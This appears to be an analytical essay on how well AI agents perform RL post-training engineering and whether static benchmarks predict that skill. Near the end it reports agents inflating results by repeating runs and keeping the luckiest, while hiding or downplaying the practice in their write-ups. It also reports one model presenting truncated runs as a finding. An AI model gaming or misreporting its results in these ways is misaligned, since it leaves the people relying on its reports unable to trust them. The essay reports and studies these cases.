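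This kind of gap is easy to miss in PostTrainBench-Lite, a smaller version that OpenAI introduced in July 2026 with the GPT-5.6 system card. It uses three of the base models and four tests (AIME, BFCL, GSM8K and HumanEval) and allows five hours. Each result is the share of the difference between the untrained and official models that the agent closed, limited to between 0 and 1. Gao and colleagues' agent scored 53.29 out of 100, slightly above GPT-5.5. It closed 95% of the difference on BFCL, 69% on GSM8K and 49% on HumanEval, but none on AIME. All four tests have checkable answers and so would suit RL, yet an agent can score above 50 without improving on the hardest one.

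Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) got a similar gain in *RSI-Prime* from a much stronger starting point. They fine-tuned GLM-5.3 on 350 recorded sessions, keeping only those in which the target model had closed more than half of the gap to its official version. The agent's score on six of the tests rose from 36.56 to 45.61. It reached 48.24 when they also let GLM-5.3 read the recorded agent's poor decisions without training it to imitate them. Evaluation and diagnosis made up 38% of the decisions in the recordings, and data preparation 27%. An agent's PostTrainBench score therefore seems to depend heavily on how well it chooses data and reads test results. An RL engineer needs these skills too, but they don't include running a live loop.

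### Inability, habit or a sensible choice

The audit is consistent with three explanations for why the agents rarely used RL. They may have been unable to build an RL training loop, used SFT out of habit, or correctly judged that SFT was the best use of ten hours.

Inability explains some of the weakest results. Qwen3 Max often stopped after 30 minutes to three hours without producing a valid model, and Gao and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter agent, before its extra training, completed a run in only ten of the 28 tasks. Agents that struggle with SFT would be unlikely to manage GRPO. The audit provides less support for this explanation among the stronger agents. A failed attempt at RL would normally leave a script, and Rank and colleagues found no RL scripts from the GPT or Gemini agents. This suggests that these agents didn't try RL. If so, the audit contains no evidence about whether they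 would have succeeded.

SFT was arguably a sensible choice, at least to begin with. It repairs formatting quickly, suitable data is plentiful online, and the untrained models were poor candidates for RL. They solved 1.7% of AIME problems, so at most about 13% of groups of eight attempts would have given GRPO a signal. The Gemma run also shows that one misjudged SFT run could use more than half the time, leaving little for a method with more ways to fail.

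This case is weaker for the later hours of a run. On GSM8K, the models GPT-5.2 trained with SFT alone reached 55.9%, while the official versions scored 87.0%. A model that succeeds about half the time is close to ideal for GRPO, and GSM8K answers are single numbers that a program can check immediately. Some agents were already running SFT through TRL, which also offers GRPO. Yet only agents driven by Claude models tried GRPO.

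The agents generally stopped before they ran out of time. GPT-5.3 Codex stopped after an average of 1 hour 39 minutes at its high reasoning setting and 53 minutes at medium, and Sonnet 4.5 typically stopped within two or three hours. When Rank and colleagues offered 20 hours, agents often finished well before the tenth hour. Longer runs tended to score higher within each scaffold, although Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five hours. An engineer with eight hours left and a model 30 points short of the official version would normally try something else. A short time limit can explain why an agent starts with SFT, but not why it stops there with most of its time left.

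Habit explains this behaviour better, and *TrainExplorer* offers some experimental support. The paper argues that agents get locked in to the first strategy they think of and then make only small adjustments. Zheng and colleagues cite a similar finding by Lim and colleagues (2026), whose agents could repair their code and rerun training many times but rarely changed their initial strategy in response to the results.

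To counter this, the TrainExplorer system has a planning agent select candidate methods from a library of more than 300 post-training papers before any training starts. These methods can include RL as well as ways of selecting, generating and cleaning data. Three other agents then propose experiments, run them and analyse the results, changing one component of the pipeline at a time. With GLM-5.2 as the driver model, TrainExplorer scored 39.0 on PostTrainBench, while the same model in Claude Code scored 31.7. TrainExplorer also switched strategy more often, at a rate of 37.5% against 9.5% for Claude Code.

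The planning stage and the rule of changing one component at a time both helped. In tests on the smallest base model, the full system scored 37.8, compared with 32.5 without the planning stage and 34.2 without the rule. The driver model was the same throughout, so it must have been capable of better strategies than it usually chose, at least when it had access to the relevant papers.

However, changing strategy does not necessarily mean switching to RL. Almost half of the 7.3-point gain over Claude Code came from BFCL, where the score rose from 48% to 92%, and agents can do very well on BFCL with better-organised SFT. *AutoTrainess* (2026) gives agents written guidance for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation. In *TrainExplorer*'s table, GPT-5.4's BFCL score rises from 23.6% in the ordinary Codex scaffold to 96.8% with this guidance, and its overall score rises from 19.0 to 26.9.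 Guidance can therefore greatly change how good the same driver model appears to be at post-training, which is another reason not to treat a low score or a missing method as a fixed limit on ability.

The stronger agents most likely stuck with SFT out of habit. It was the right place to start on nearly all of these tasks, but the agents kept refining it when a second method might have helped more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a partial exception, since it often moved on to RL when answers could be checked. Running the same 28 tasks with an instruction to use GRPO after SFT would help separate habit from inability, because an agent that had stuck with SFT only out of habit should then produce a working RL stage.

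## What happens when the task calls for a live training loop?

Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a small version of this experiment in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 post-train Qwen3-1.7B for AIME, one of the hardest tests in PostTrainBench. The agent proposed SFT, but a human reviewer asked it to spend most of its budget on RL instead. The agent then checked the untrained model, found that it could already produce answers in the required format, and started RL without a warm-up. The agent could evidently build an RL stage when asked, but its runs reached their best score early. After that, it moved settings back and forth and repeated attempts it had recorded as failures in its own journal.

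Without such a request, the agent avoided RL even when it received good advice. On HumanEval, a second agent, which evaluated the main agent's models, repeatedly suggested an RL stage. The main agent wrote an RL training script but never launched it, so an audit of scripts alone could mistake this run for one that used RL. The main agent adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about details such as settings and formatting, but none of the 21 that would have changed its strategy. This suggests that the agent avoided RL out of habit rather than inability, at least for one driver model on single-response tasks.

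### Six tasks on three levels

Chen and colleagues designed the hardest tasks in *Agent^2 RL-Bench* to require a simulator, which AIME and HumanEval don't need. They published the paper in April 2026 and revised it in May. Microsoft's page for the paper links the benchmark to RD-Agent, the company's open-source tool for automating research and development.

Each run starts in an isolated workspace with a target model, task data, instructions and a grading API that scores the agent's submissions. The agent can train, submit and revise until a fixed budget runs out. Recording software saves every submission and code revision, and another tool turns this record into a structured report, so a reader can trace a score back to the method that produced it.

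The six tasks fall into three levels, and each level adds a requirement that the one below it lacks:

- Static rule-based training uses a fixed rule to score the model, such as a check that a number is correct. The agent can work from static data throughout.
- Judge-based optimization replaces the rule with a judge, which suits responses that have no single right answer. The agent has to get a training signal out of judgments that may be noisy or easy to please.
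- Closed-loop online RL requires the agent to build the whole cycle of rollouts and updates.

ALFWorld, the household simulator, is the clearest case of the third level. DeepSearchQA, another of the six tasks, consists of questions that take many web searches to answer.

### One large gain

Chen and colleagues tested five agent systems and six driver models. In the best ALFWorld run, which combined an SFT warm-up with GRPO on live rollouts, the target model's success rate rose from 4.85% to 93.28%. ALFWorld's standard test has 134 games set in rooms that don't appear in the training games, and a score of 93.28% corresponds to winning 125 of them.

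The starting score of 5.97% in the first version corresponds to 8 games. The revised score of 4.85% corresponds to 6.5 games, which suggests that Chen and colleagues measured the untrained model again and averaged two passes. The change does not affect the result.

On DeepSearchQA, the first version reports a gain of only 2.75 points, which is within the noise of the evaluation. Suppose a model answers 20% of the questions correctly on average on a 134-question test. If it takes the test three times without any training, its best score will typically be about 2.9 points above its average. An agent that submits several models and keeps the best can easily produce a gain of this size by luck.

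The small gain does not show that the agents failed to build a training loop for DeepSearchQA, because even a correct loop might have produced little gain within the budget. OffSeeker found that web research is slow and expensive to train on.

Supervised training produced most of the agents' successes. In the first version, online RL was the best final method only on ALFWorld.

### How much did the warm-up contribute?

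The rise from 4.85% to 93.28% covers both the warm-up and GRPO, so it does not show how much GRPO added. Other results on ALFWorld give some idea of what each stage could have done alone.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, cite earlier work in which SFT on expert trajectories brought 7-billion-parameter models to between 70% and 90%. They also tested released models that other researchers had trained with RL, using either GRPO or GiGPO, a related method that assigns credit to individual steps. *AgentRL* (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld and four other agent tasks together.

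| Method | Model trained | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert trajectories | Several 7B models | – | 70–90% |
| GRPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0% | 60.5% |
| GiGPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0% | 79.1% |
| GiGPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 18.7% | 91.8% |
| RL on five tasks (*AgentRL*) | GLM-4-9B | – | 93.3% |
| SFT warm-up, then GRPO, run by an agent | Target model in *Agent^2 RL-Bench* | 4.85% | 93.28% |

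The rows are only roughly comparable because the models, prompts and test conditions differ, but they still show that SFT can produce most of the gain without RL. GRPO added about 23 of the 88 points if the agent's warm-up brought the model to 70%, and about 3 if it brought the model to 90%. A short warm-up may have left the model well below 70%, in which case most of the gain came from GRPO.

RL can also produce large gains from a very low start. The 1.5-billion-parameter model began at 3.0%, lower than the agent's target model, and still reached 60.5% with GRPO. A warm-up probably helped in the agent's run but may not have been necessary. The usual reason for one still applies to the harder games. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) reports baseline success rates from 20% on tasks with two objects to 95% on tasks that only involve moving one. The untrained model's few successes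 were probably on the easy types, so without a warm-up GRPO would have had little to learn from on the harder ones.

Either stage could have produced much of the gain alone, so the share credited to each depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Comparing the final score with the score just before GRPO began would show what GRPO added to that particular warm-up. Continuing SFT from the same point with the same amount of compute would show whether the agent needed GRPO at all. The second comparison matters more here because the argument against static benchmarks is that SFT can replace the live training loop.

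Sometimes an RL stage adds nothing after SFT. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports this for a small web agent, although expert supervision had raised the base model's score by 30 points on the same tasks. The paper recommends a quick check before starting GRPO, comparing the model's success when it always picks its most probable token with what it reaches by sampling. GRPO learns from sampled attempts, so if those are no better, supervision is a better use of the budget.

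### Demonstrations from a short script

Demonstrations are also unusually easy to get in ALFWorld. Chen and Chen wrote a script called Patrol that contains no language model. It counts where each kind of object appears in the training games, then visits the most likely places first. At each stop it checks only whether the target object is there. After finding it, Patrol follows a fixed sequence for the type of task, such as take, clean and place. Patrol solved all 134 test games in an average of 9.7 steps. The expert program that comes with ALFWorld solves 90.3%, so the agent's trained model did slightly better than that program and worse than Patrol.

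A capable driver model could write a script like this and run it on the training games to produce thousands of nearly perfect demonstrations. The script always does the same thing in the same situation, which is the favourable case for imitation in Foster, Block and Misra's theory. The demonstrations would include no examples of recovering from mistakes, but most mistakes in ALFWorld are easy to undo. An agent that did this might well score above 90% with SFT alone, though nobody seems to have published the experiment.

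### Recipes that already existed

The agent did not have to invent a method. *AgentRL* reached 93.3% on ALFWorld in October 2025, half a year before *Agent^2 RL-Bench* came out, and the GiGPO researchers had reported 90.8% with a 7-billion-parameter model the same year. Infini-AI-Lab supplies a container image of the environment with its training recipe, so users don't have to assemble the simulator themselves. Even without looking anything up, an agent could know the general approach from its driver model's training data.

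*AgentRL* also shows how much specialised training improves performance on ALFWorld. Without it, GPT-4o solved 28.3% of the tasks and DeepSeek-R1 solved 51.4%, both far below the trained 9-billion-parameter model. Someone who gets ordinary RL working on this benchmark can expect a very large gain.

The 93.28% is therefore better evidence that an agent can assemble and run a known kind of loop than that it can design one. Assembling and running a loop still takes engineering skill. The agent had to get the simulator, inference engine and training program to work together on its own target model, within a budget, and most of the agents Chen and colleagues tested did worse.

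### What can a single run show?

One success proves that the agent can build a working loop, but it is very little evidence of how often the agent would succeed. An agent that succeeds in its only attempt could have a true success rate as low as 5%, since at that rate it would still succeed one time in twenty.

Highlighting the best run weakens the evidence further. Suppose ten combinations of agent system and driver model each have a 10% chance of building a good loop. There is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and a paper would naturally report that run first, even though none of the ten would be a reliable RL engineer. Chen and colleagues accept this in their revision, which concludes that "stable agent-driven RL post-training remains rare under fixed budgets".

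The same caution applies to comparing driver models. In the first version, changing the driver model within one scaffold moved the gain on interactive tasks from near zero to 78 points. If building a loop either works or fails, a gap this large can appear between two equally good drivers. If each driver has a 50% success rate, two drivers will get opposite results half the time, and four will have at least one success and one failure 87.5% of the time. The revised abstract replaces the 78-point comparison with a safer description, "large single-run differences across agent stacks".

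Ordinary variation in tuning is unlikely to explain a 78-point gap. When Lim and colleagues ran each of their agents three times on GSM8K, the standard deviations were between 4 and 10 points. A gap several times larger probably means that one agent got its training to work and the other did not. The successful agent may not have used RL, however, since a good SFT run could also produce a gain that large on ALFWorld.

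The revision also corrects the source of the ALFWorld result from "an RL-only agent" to "one RL-oriented run". The agent used SFT before RL.

### Does the benchmark meet its own standard?

Chen and colleagues fault earlier benchmarks for rewarding SFT, but supervised approaches also performed best on most tasks in their own benchmark, *Agent^2 RL-Bench*. An agent could presumably earn a good overall score on it with SFT and little or no online RL, just as it could on PostTrainBench.

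This is a bigger problem on the third level than on the first two, which are there for comparison. If the grader scores only the trained model, a model fine-tuned on scripted demonstrations can get the same score as one trained in a loop, even when the task calls for trajectory collection. Supervised fine-tuning can largely solve ALFWorld, which provides the benchmark's best evidence.

A high ALFWorld score doesn't even show that the trained model uses its observations. The released RL models that Chen and Chen tested receive a list of permitted actions at every step. If the list includes taking a bowl from the cabinet, the bowl must be there. When Chen and Chen blanked out every observation, leaving only the list, the 7-billion-parameter GiGPO model still solved 74.6% of the games. It solved 83.6% when they kept the observations but added false actions to the list, and only 23.9% when they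 blanked out the observations and added false actions. When a message reported that an action had failed, the model nearly always continued as if it had succeeded.

*Agent^2 RL-Bench* improves on benchmarks that report only a final score mainly through its records. These can show that the agent launched GRPO, that the rollouts came from the updated model, and which stage produced each submission. Chen and colleagues had to examine the methods as well as the scores to determine that ALFWorld was the only task where online RL won. The benchmark therefore mostly fails to meet its own standard unless someone reads the records.

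Supervised routes may have succeeded because SFT was the better choice for those tasks and budgets, or because the agents built RL loops too poor to compete with it. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what a competent engineer could achieve with RL on the same task and budget. On ALFWorld, published results show that RL can do very well, though not necessarily within the agents' budget. On DeepSearchQA, the lack of progress could be due to the agents, the task or both.

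### Newer agents, given a loop to run

Gao et al. and Zheng et al. both discuss *Agent^2 RL-Bench* in their November 2026 papers, but they tested their agents on PostTrainBench. The best evidence about RL engineering by newer driver models comes instead from experiments in which humans supply a training recipe and agents look after the run.

In *AutoRL*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a system of agents to manage a live training run. Four agents watch the training signals, rollouts, evaluation scores and hardware. When something looks wrong or progress stalls, three others propose changes and criticise one another's proposals, and an eighth decides what to apply. Some changes take effect while the run continues, but others require stopping it and resuming from a checkpoint.

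In one test, Tang and colleagues started training LongCat-Flash-Lite on mathematics with a deliberately poor recipe that had a crude grading program and no KL penalty. Training looked normal at first, but without intervention, the model's accuracy fell from about 65% to 56.05%. When AutoRL managed the training, accuracy rose to 73.16%. AutoRL's agents found and fixed several faults in the grader, including misread answer options and mishandled units, and added a KL penalty.

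A longer run trained the same model as a coding agent for 14.7 days, with up to 400 turns per rollout. The run failed 11 times. Seven failures came from invalid numbers in the calculations and three from workers or communication. AutoRL caused the other by changing a precision setting to fix an earlier problem. It undid that change, kept the rest of the repair and resumed. The model's score rose from 52.29% to 63.20%, with a peak of 65.13%. Without a comparison run, the result shows that agents can keep a difficult loop going for two weeks, but not how much their adjustments helped the model learn.

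The comparison with an ordinary agent is more relevant to benchmarks. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol, in the standard Codex scaffold, the same job of supervising mathematics training for Qwen3-4B. Its best accuracy was 32.11%, compared with 31.32% for the unchanged recipe and 41.58% for AutoRL with the same driver model. The Codex agent restored earlier checkpoints four times and spent 122 of its 273 training steps repeating earlier ones. Its final model also scored 31.80% on MBPP, a test of simple programming, compared with 62.55% for the untrained model.

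That last result may not be typical. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the unchanged recipe hurt performance on MBPP, while the Codex agent's model stayed close to its starting score. Overall, though, a strong driver model in a general scaffold did little better than no supervision, while a scaffold designed for RL gained about ten points. Replacing GPT-6.1 Sol with GLM-5.2 inside AutoRL lowered the best accuracy by 8.69 points, far less than the 78-point gap between drivers in *Agent^2 RL-Bench*. The tasks differ, but a smaller gap is what one would expect if the largest differences between drivers come from whether they get a loop to run at all.

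AutoRL's agents refined the training recipe rather than replacing it. In the Qwen3-4B run, they made 131 initial proposals and put 20 changes into effect. Three proposals would have redesigned the learning rule, but none of them was used in the run.

In *Can LLM Agents Automate Reinforcement Learning for Text-to-Speech?*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) gave an agent more of the design work. The agent had to improve CosyVoice2, a text-to-speech model, starting from a published paper that left 14 settings unstated. Its reproduction of the paper's method used 33 GPU-hours and produced a gain no larger than the variation between random seeds.

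The agent made real progress once it noticed that its training data was out of date. It had generated pairs of better and worse recordings from the original model and kept using them as the model changed. When it generated new pairs from the current model, the word error rate in English fell to 2.47%, from 2.85% for the original model. Generating training data from the current model is the basic idea of online training, and the agent arrived at it by examining its own run. But humans were guiding it closely at this stage and allowed one testable change per round.

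Later the humans pointed out that many recordings still sounded bad, but didn't suggest a fix. The agent read 11 papers, switched to a different part of the speech model and trained it with GRPO. The share of bad recordings fell from 13.4% to 6.1%. The agent had also designed its own version of the reward for naturalness. On Chinese speech, the improvement was real, but the training measure overstated it by 43% to 56% compared with a measure the agent never saw.

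## Do high scores on static benchmarks predict this skill anyway?

Testing an agent on a live training loop can take days of GPU time, so most people will keep judging agents by their scores on static benchmarks, which need less compute. This would do little harm if agents with high scores were usually good at RL engineering too. The argument against static benchmarks depends on the premise that the abilities behind a high score do not reliably carry over to RL engineering.

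### Leaving a skill out and overstating it

A benchmark can omit a skill without being misleading. Apart from its faulty tasks, SWE-bench accurately counts the patches that passed. Its score overstates an agent's skill at RL engineering only when someone uses it to estimate that skill and the estimate is too high.

PostTrainBench makes this mistake easier than SWE-bench does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the results and explains that the score combines results across four base models and seven tests, and so "reflects broad post-training competence" rather than performance on any one of them. That describes the averaging fairly, but RL is a large part of post-training, so a reader could easily credit a high-scoring agent with an RL skill it never used.

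An invented example shows how little a high score can mean. Suppose that 30 out of 100 agents can build a working RL loop and 70 cannot. On some static benchmark, 90% of the able agents score high, but so do 80% of the others, because SFT is enough. The chance that a high-scoring agent can build the loop is then

P(able | high score) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83

or about 33%. Before seeing the score, one would have said 30%.

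A high score is weak evidence here because so many of the agents that can't build the loop also score high. If only 20% of them did, a high score would raise the chance that an agent can build the loop to 66%. A low score is more useful in the original example. Only 3 of the 17 low-scoring agents can build the loop, so a low score cuts the chance from 30% to 18%. A benchmark may therefore help rule agents out even if it does little to identify those that can build the loop.

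Nobody has measured the real percentages. They also change as scores rise, because more of the agents that cannot build a loop will score high.

### The case for a general factor

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order on both tests and 0 means no relation. For tests from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for tests from the same field. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.68 means that whichever of two models scores higher on one test also scores higher on the other about three times in four.

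Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. SWE-bench Verified had a weight of 0.23, and the highest weight was 0.30. Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general capability.

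These results give defenders of static benchmarks a good argument. RL engineers and agents on SWE-bench both have to read unfamiliar code, keep track of a long job and debug programs. If these tasks all depend on one general ability, a high SWE-bench score predicts skill at RL engineering even though no SWE-bench task contains a training loop.

The correlations depend heavily on which models one compares, as Epoch AI itself warns. The results for one of its benchmarks run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will come out in the same order on almost any test. But someone choosing an agent usually compares models released within a few months of one another. The standard formula for the correlation within a narrower group is

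r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

where r is the correlation over all models and u is the spread of scores in the narrower group divided by the spread overall. With r = 0.73 and u = 1/3, the correlation falls to about 0.34.

Recent coding scores show how weak the relation can become. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model, includes results for six models on three tests of coding agents:

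| Model | DeepSWE 1.1 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% | 43.6% | 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 53.4% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 47.5% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.9% | 53.5% | 44.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 50.9% | 55.8% |

Across six models, the rank correlation is 0.03 between DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4, −0.20 between DeepSWE and FrontierCode, and 0.49 between FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 4. Some of the reordering is probably noise, because the sample is small and the top four DeepSWE scores are within 1.4 points. Still, Gemini 3.8 Flash came second on DeepSWE and last on the other two. If one coding benchmark predicts another this poorly, it is unlikely to predict much about the same models' ability at RL engineering.

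Adding one weak model makes the tests appear to agree much better. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), from the coding company Cognition, reports that the company's older model SWE-1.7 scored 37.7% on DeepSWE and 7.6% on Terminal-Bench 4. SWE-1.7 ranks last on both tests, and including it raises the correlation between them from 0.03 to 0.39.

Even a strong correlation would not show how well any of the models performs. Cognition lists seven models' scores on both Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the later Terminal-Bench 4. The rank correlation is 0.71, about the same as Epoch AI's median, but Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% on the first and 20.3% on the second. Similarly, the best coding agents could also be the best RL engineers and still fail to build a working loop most of the time.

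### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI's *Claudiness* essay gives two possible reasons why one factor explains so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and the scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them. Benchmark scores look about the same in both worlds, but training on coding would also make a model good at RL engineering only in the deep world.

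The essay finds a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker component, which was only borderline significant. Models that score high on this component do well at tasks such as operating a computer, but less well at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of them are Claude models, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness". In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found a similar split between newer models. Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167.

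The *ADELE technical blog* is more critical of the whole approach. It argues that the number of factors researchers find depends on which models and benchmarks they include, and that it is unclear how the results extend to new benchmarks or real use. This is a serious problem for predicting an unmeasured skill, because the prediction has to hold outside the tests that produced the factor.

AI companies have a reason to train their models for RL engineering, since it makes up much of their own work. Coding scores and RL skill could therefore rise together in their main models even if the two abilities aren't inherently linked. In that case, the correlation would not hold for an agent with narrower training. Gao and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter agent on recorded post-training sessions, and it scored slightly higher on PostTrainBench than GPT-5.5, which is presumably much better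 at most other things.

Coding scores are hard to compare directly with PostTrainBench scores, because a PostTrainBench score measures a driver model and a scaffold together. GLM-5.2 ranked below GPT-5.6 Sol when it ran in Claude Code, but above it when it ran in the TrainExplorer system.

Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by running four driver models in one scaffold, but four is too few for a convincing comparison. By chance alone, a coding test would rank four models in the same order as their results one time in 24, and with only one adjacent pair swapped one time in eight. A useful study would run a dozen or more models on both kinds of task in the same scaffold, and no one seems to have published one.

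PostTrainBench scores wouldn't be enough to show whether static benchmarks predict skill at engineering online RL systems, because an agent can earn those scores without using RL. In the March 2026 results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used RL most often but scored lower than Claude Opus 4.6, which hardly used it.

The general factor still helps a good deal in predicting whether an agent can build a loop when the models being compared are years apart, such as a leading model from 2026 and one from 2023. It helps much less in choosing between recent models, or in deciding whether any of them can do the job reliably.

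### Evidence that engineering ability carries over

Leading models already seem to be speeding up AI research, which supports the view that their abilities carry over. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a report in which METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly about 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the acceleration probably came from AI's contribution to research.

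Some of that help probably went into RL, since AI companies rely on RL so much. But the estimate covers the output of a whole company, where human researchers can catch an agent's mistakes and decide what to try next. It also rests largely on Epoch AI's index, so it measures how quickly new models improve on benchmarks. We can't infer from it how well an agent would build or repair a training loop on its own.

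Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, separated engineering from research more clearly. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tabular data can handle. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in credit for calling AI models, and a separate GPU budget.

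The agents completed all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one of them repaired a set of rented GPU machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. The only technical problem they could not solve was a bug in their own scaffold. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, and nine of the eleven who answered expected that they would. People who know the field well can evidently underestimate how far engineering ability carries over.

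The graders nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, often close to those of the original researchers, but dropped them after small, badly designed tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which worked on one of the questions using the Codex scaffold, failed in nearly all the same ways.

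Neither question was about RL, so these failures are mainly evidence of poor research judgement. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. But diagnosing an RL run takes some of the same judgement. An engineer whose reward curve is flat has to decide whether the method is wrong, the code has a bug, or the run needs more time. An agent that abandons an idea after one weak test will often choose wrongly.

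In the agents' favour, one agent did find a silent error, one that caused no crash. A repeat of the table experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding, and the agent checked the statistics and found the mistake. But it had a reason to check, because the new result contradicted an earlier one. When a policy converges to a mediocre solution, there is no such contradiction to alert the agent.

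### Similar index scores, different work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The October 2026 round used 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch's index, and Claude Fable 5.1 was slightly behind. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that both models met 65% of the grading criteria on average.

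A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the next versions. The two models were roughly tied at the top of the index, but on Hong's tasks Astra scored 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. There were so few tasks that two or three could account for most of the gap, but the index scores did not predict it. If two models with nearly equal general scores can differ this much at ordinary office and research work, they could also differ a lot at RL engineering.

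These tasks did not include building an RL loop, so they too are mostly evidence about judgement. However, GPT-6 Astra made one mistake in the October round that comes close to RL work. In a pilot experiment, it set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. An RL engineer who made this mistake would give zero reward to every answer the limit cut off, and might conclude that the policy could not solve the task. *DAPO* dealt with a version of this problem when it stopped penalising answers for exceeding the length limit.

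Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. On tasks where another model has to supply the reward, an agent might use a copy of its own underlying model as the judge. If the agent also checks the results itself, the agent and the judge may favour the same faults.

The AI company Prime Intellect also found large differences between models when it had agents work on an open-ended training problem that did not involve RL, without internet access. The models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. They included Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which score within about four points of one another on DeepSWE. The same three are 23 points apart on Terminal-Bench 4, so a harder static test may still show some of the differences that an easier one no longer shows.

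### Inventing an RL method, and using a known one

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, came closest to testing RL engineering itself. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Owen and Bye compared the agents' results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method that neither model had seen.

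*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* introduces SDPO, an RL method for tasks that return written feedback as well as a reward. The paper points out that ordinary methods learn from a single number per attempt, which makes it hard to tell which actions deserve credit. An error message often explains what went wrong. SDPO turns this text into a much more detailed training signal without needing a stronger model as a teacher.

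Neither agent found a method comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. It also slowed training, and after the same amount of training time its gain was only 15% of SDPO's. The method appeared to be based on methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical runs and keeping the luckiest. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its repeats.

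Failing to invent a method as good as SDPO is weak evidence that an agent can't build an ordinary GRPO loop. Most human RL engineers have never invented a successful RL method either. The repeated runs are more relevant to everyday engineering, because RL results vary a lot between runs and an engineer who picks the luckiest one won't know which changes helped.

Owen and Bye's follow-up tests bear more directly on RL engineering. By the time they finished, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the study by partly reimplementing SDPO from memory, but did not match the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 also fell short, even when given the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that both coming up with ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks.

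This is the best evidence here that high static scores can overstate skill at RL engineering. Astra had the highest DeepSWE score of the six models in OpenAI's comparison and had knowledge of the method, but could not get its full benefit. Fable 5.1 abandoned the method early, which resembles the behaviour Kirgis and colleagues observed. In this case, though, the method was known to work, so the fault was probably in the implementation or the settings.

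The test was still harder than getting a training loop to run. Papers usually present methods in settings where they did well, and matching the full gain can take a lot of tuning. The agents also started from an existing codebase, which presumably already contained a working loop. They had difficulty changing and tuning RL code, but the test doesn't show how well they would have assembled it.

The AutoRL experiment by Tang, Shi and colleagues suggests the same conclusion. GPT-6.1 Sol managed RL training much better in a scaffold designed for the job than in a general one, and a coding score from the general scaffold would not have shown the size of that difference.

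### RL work inside AI companies

AI companies have reason to measure this skill because an agent that can train other models might speed up the development of its own successors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of its three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, reached the company's "High" threshold in AI self-improvement, the category that covers this risk, although OpenAI treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk.

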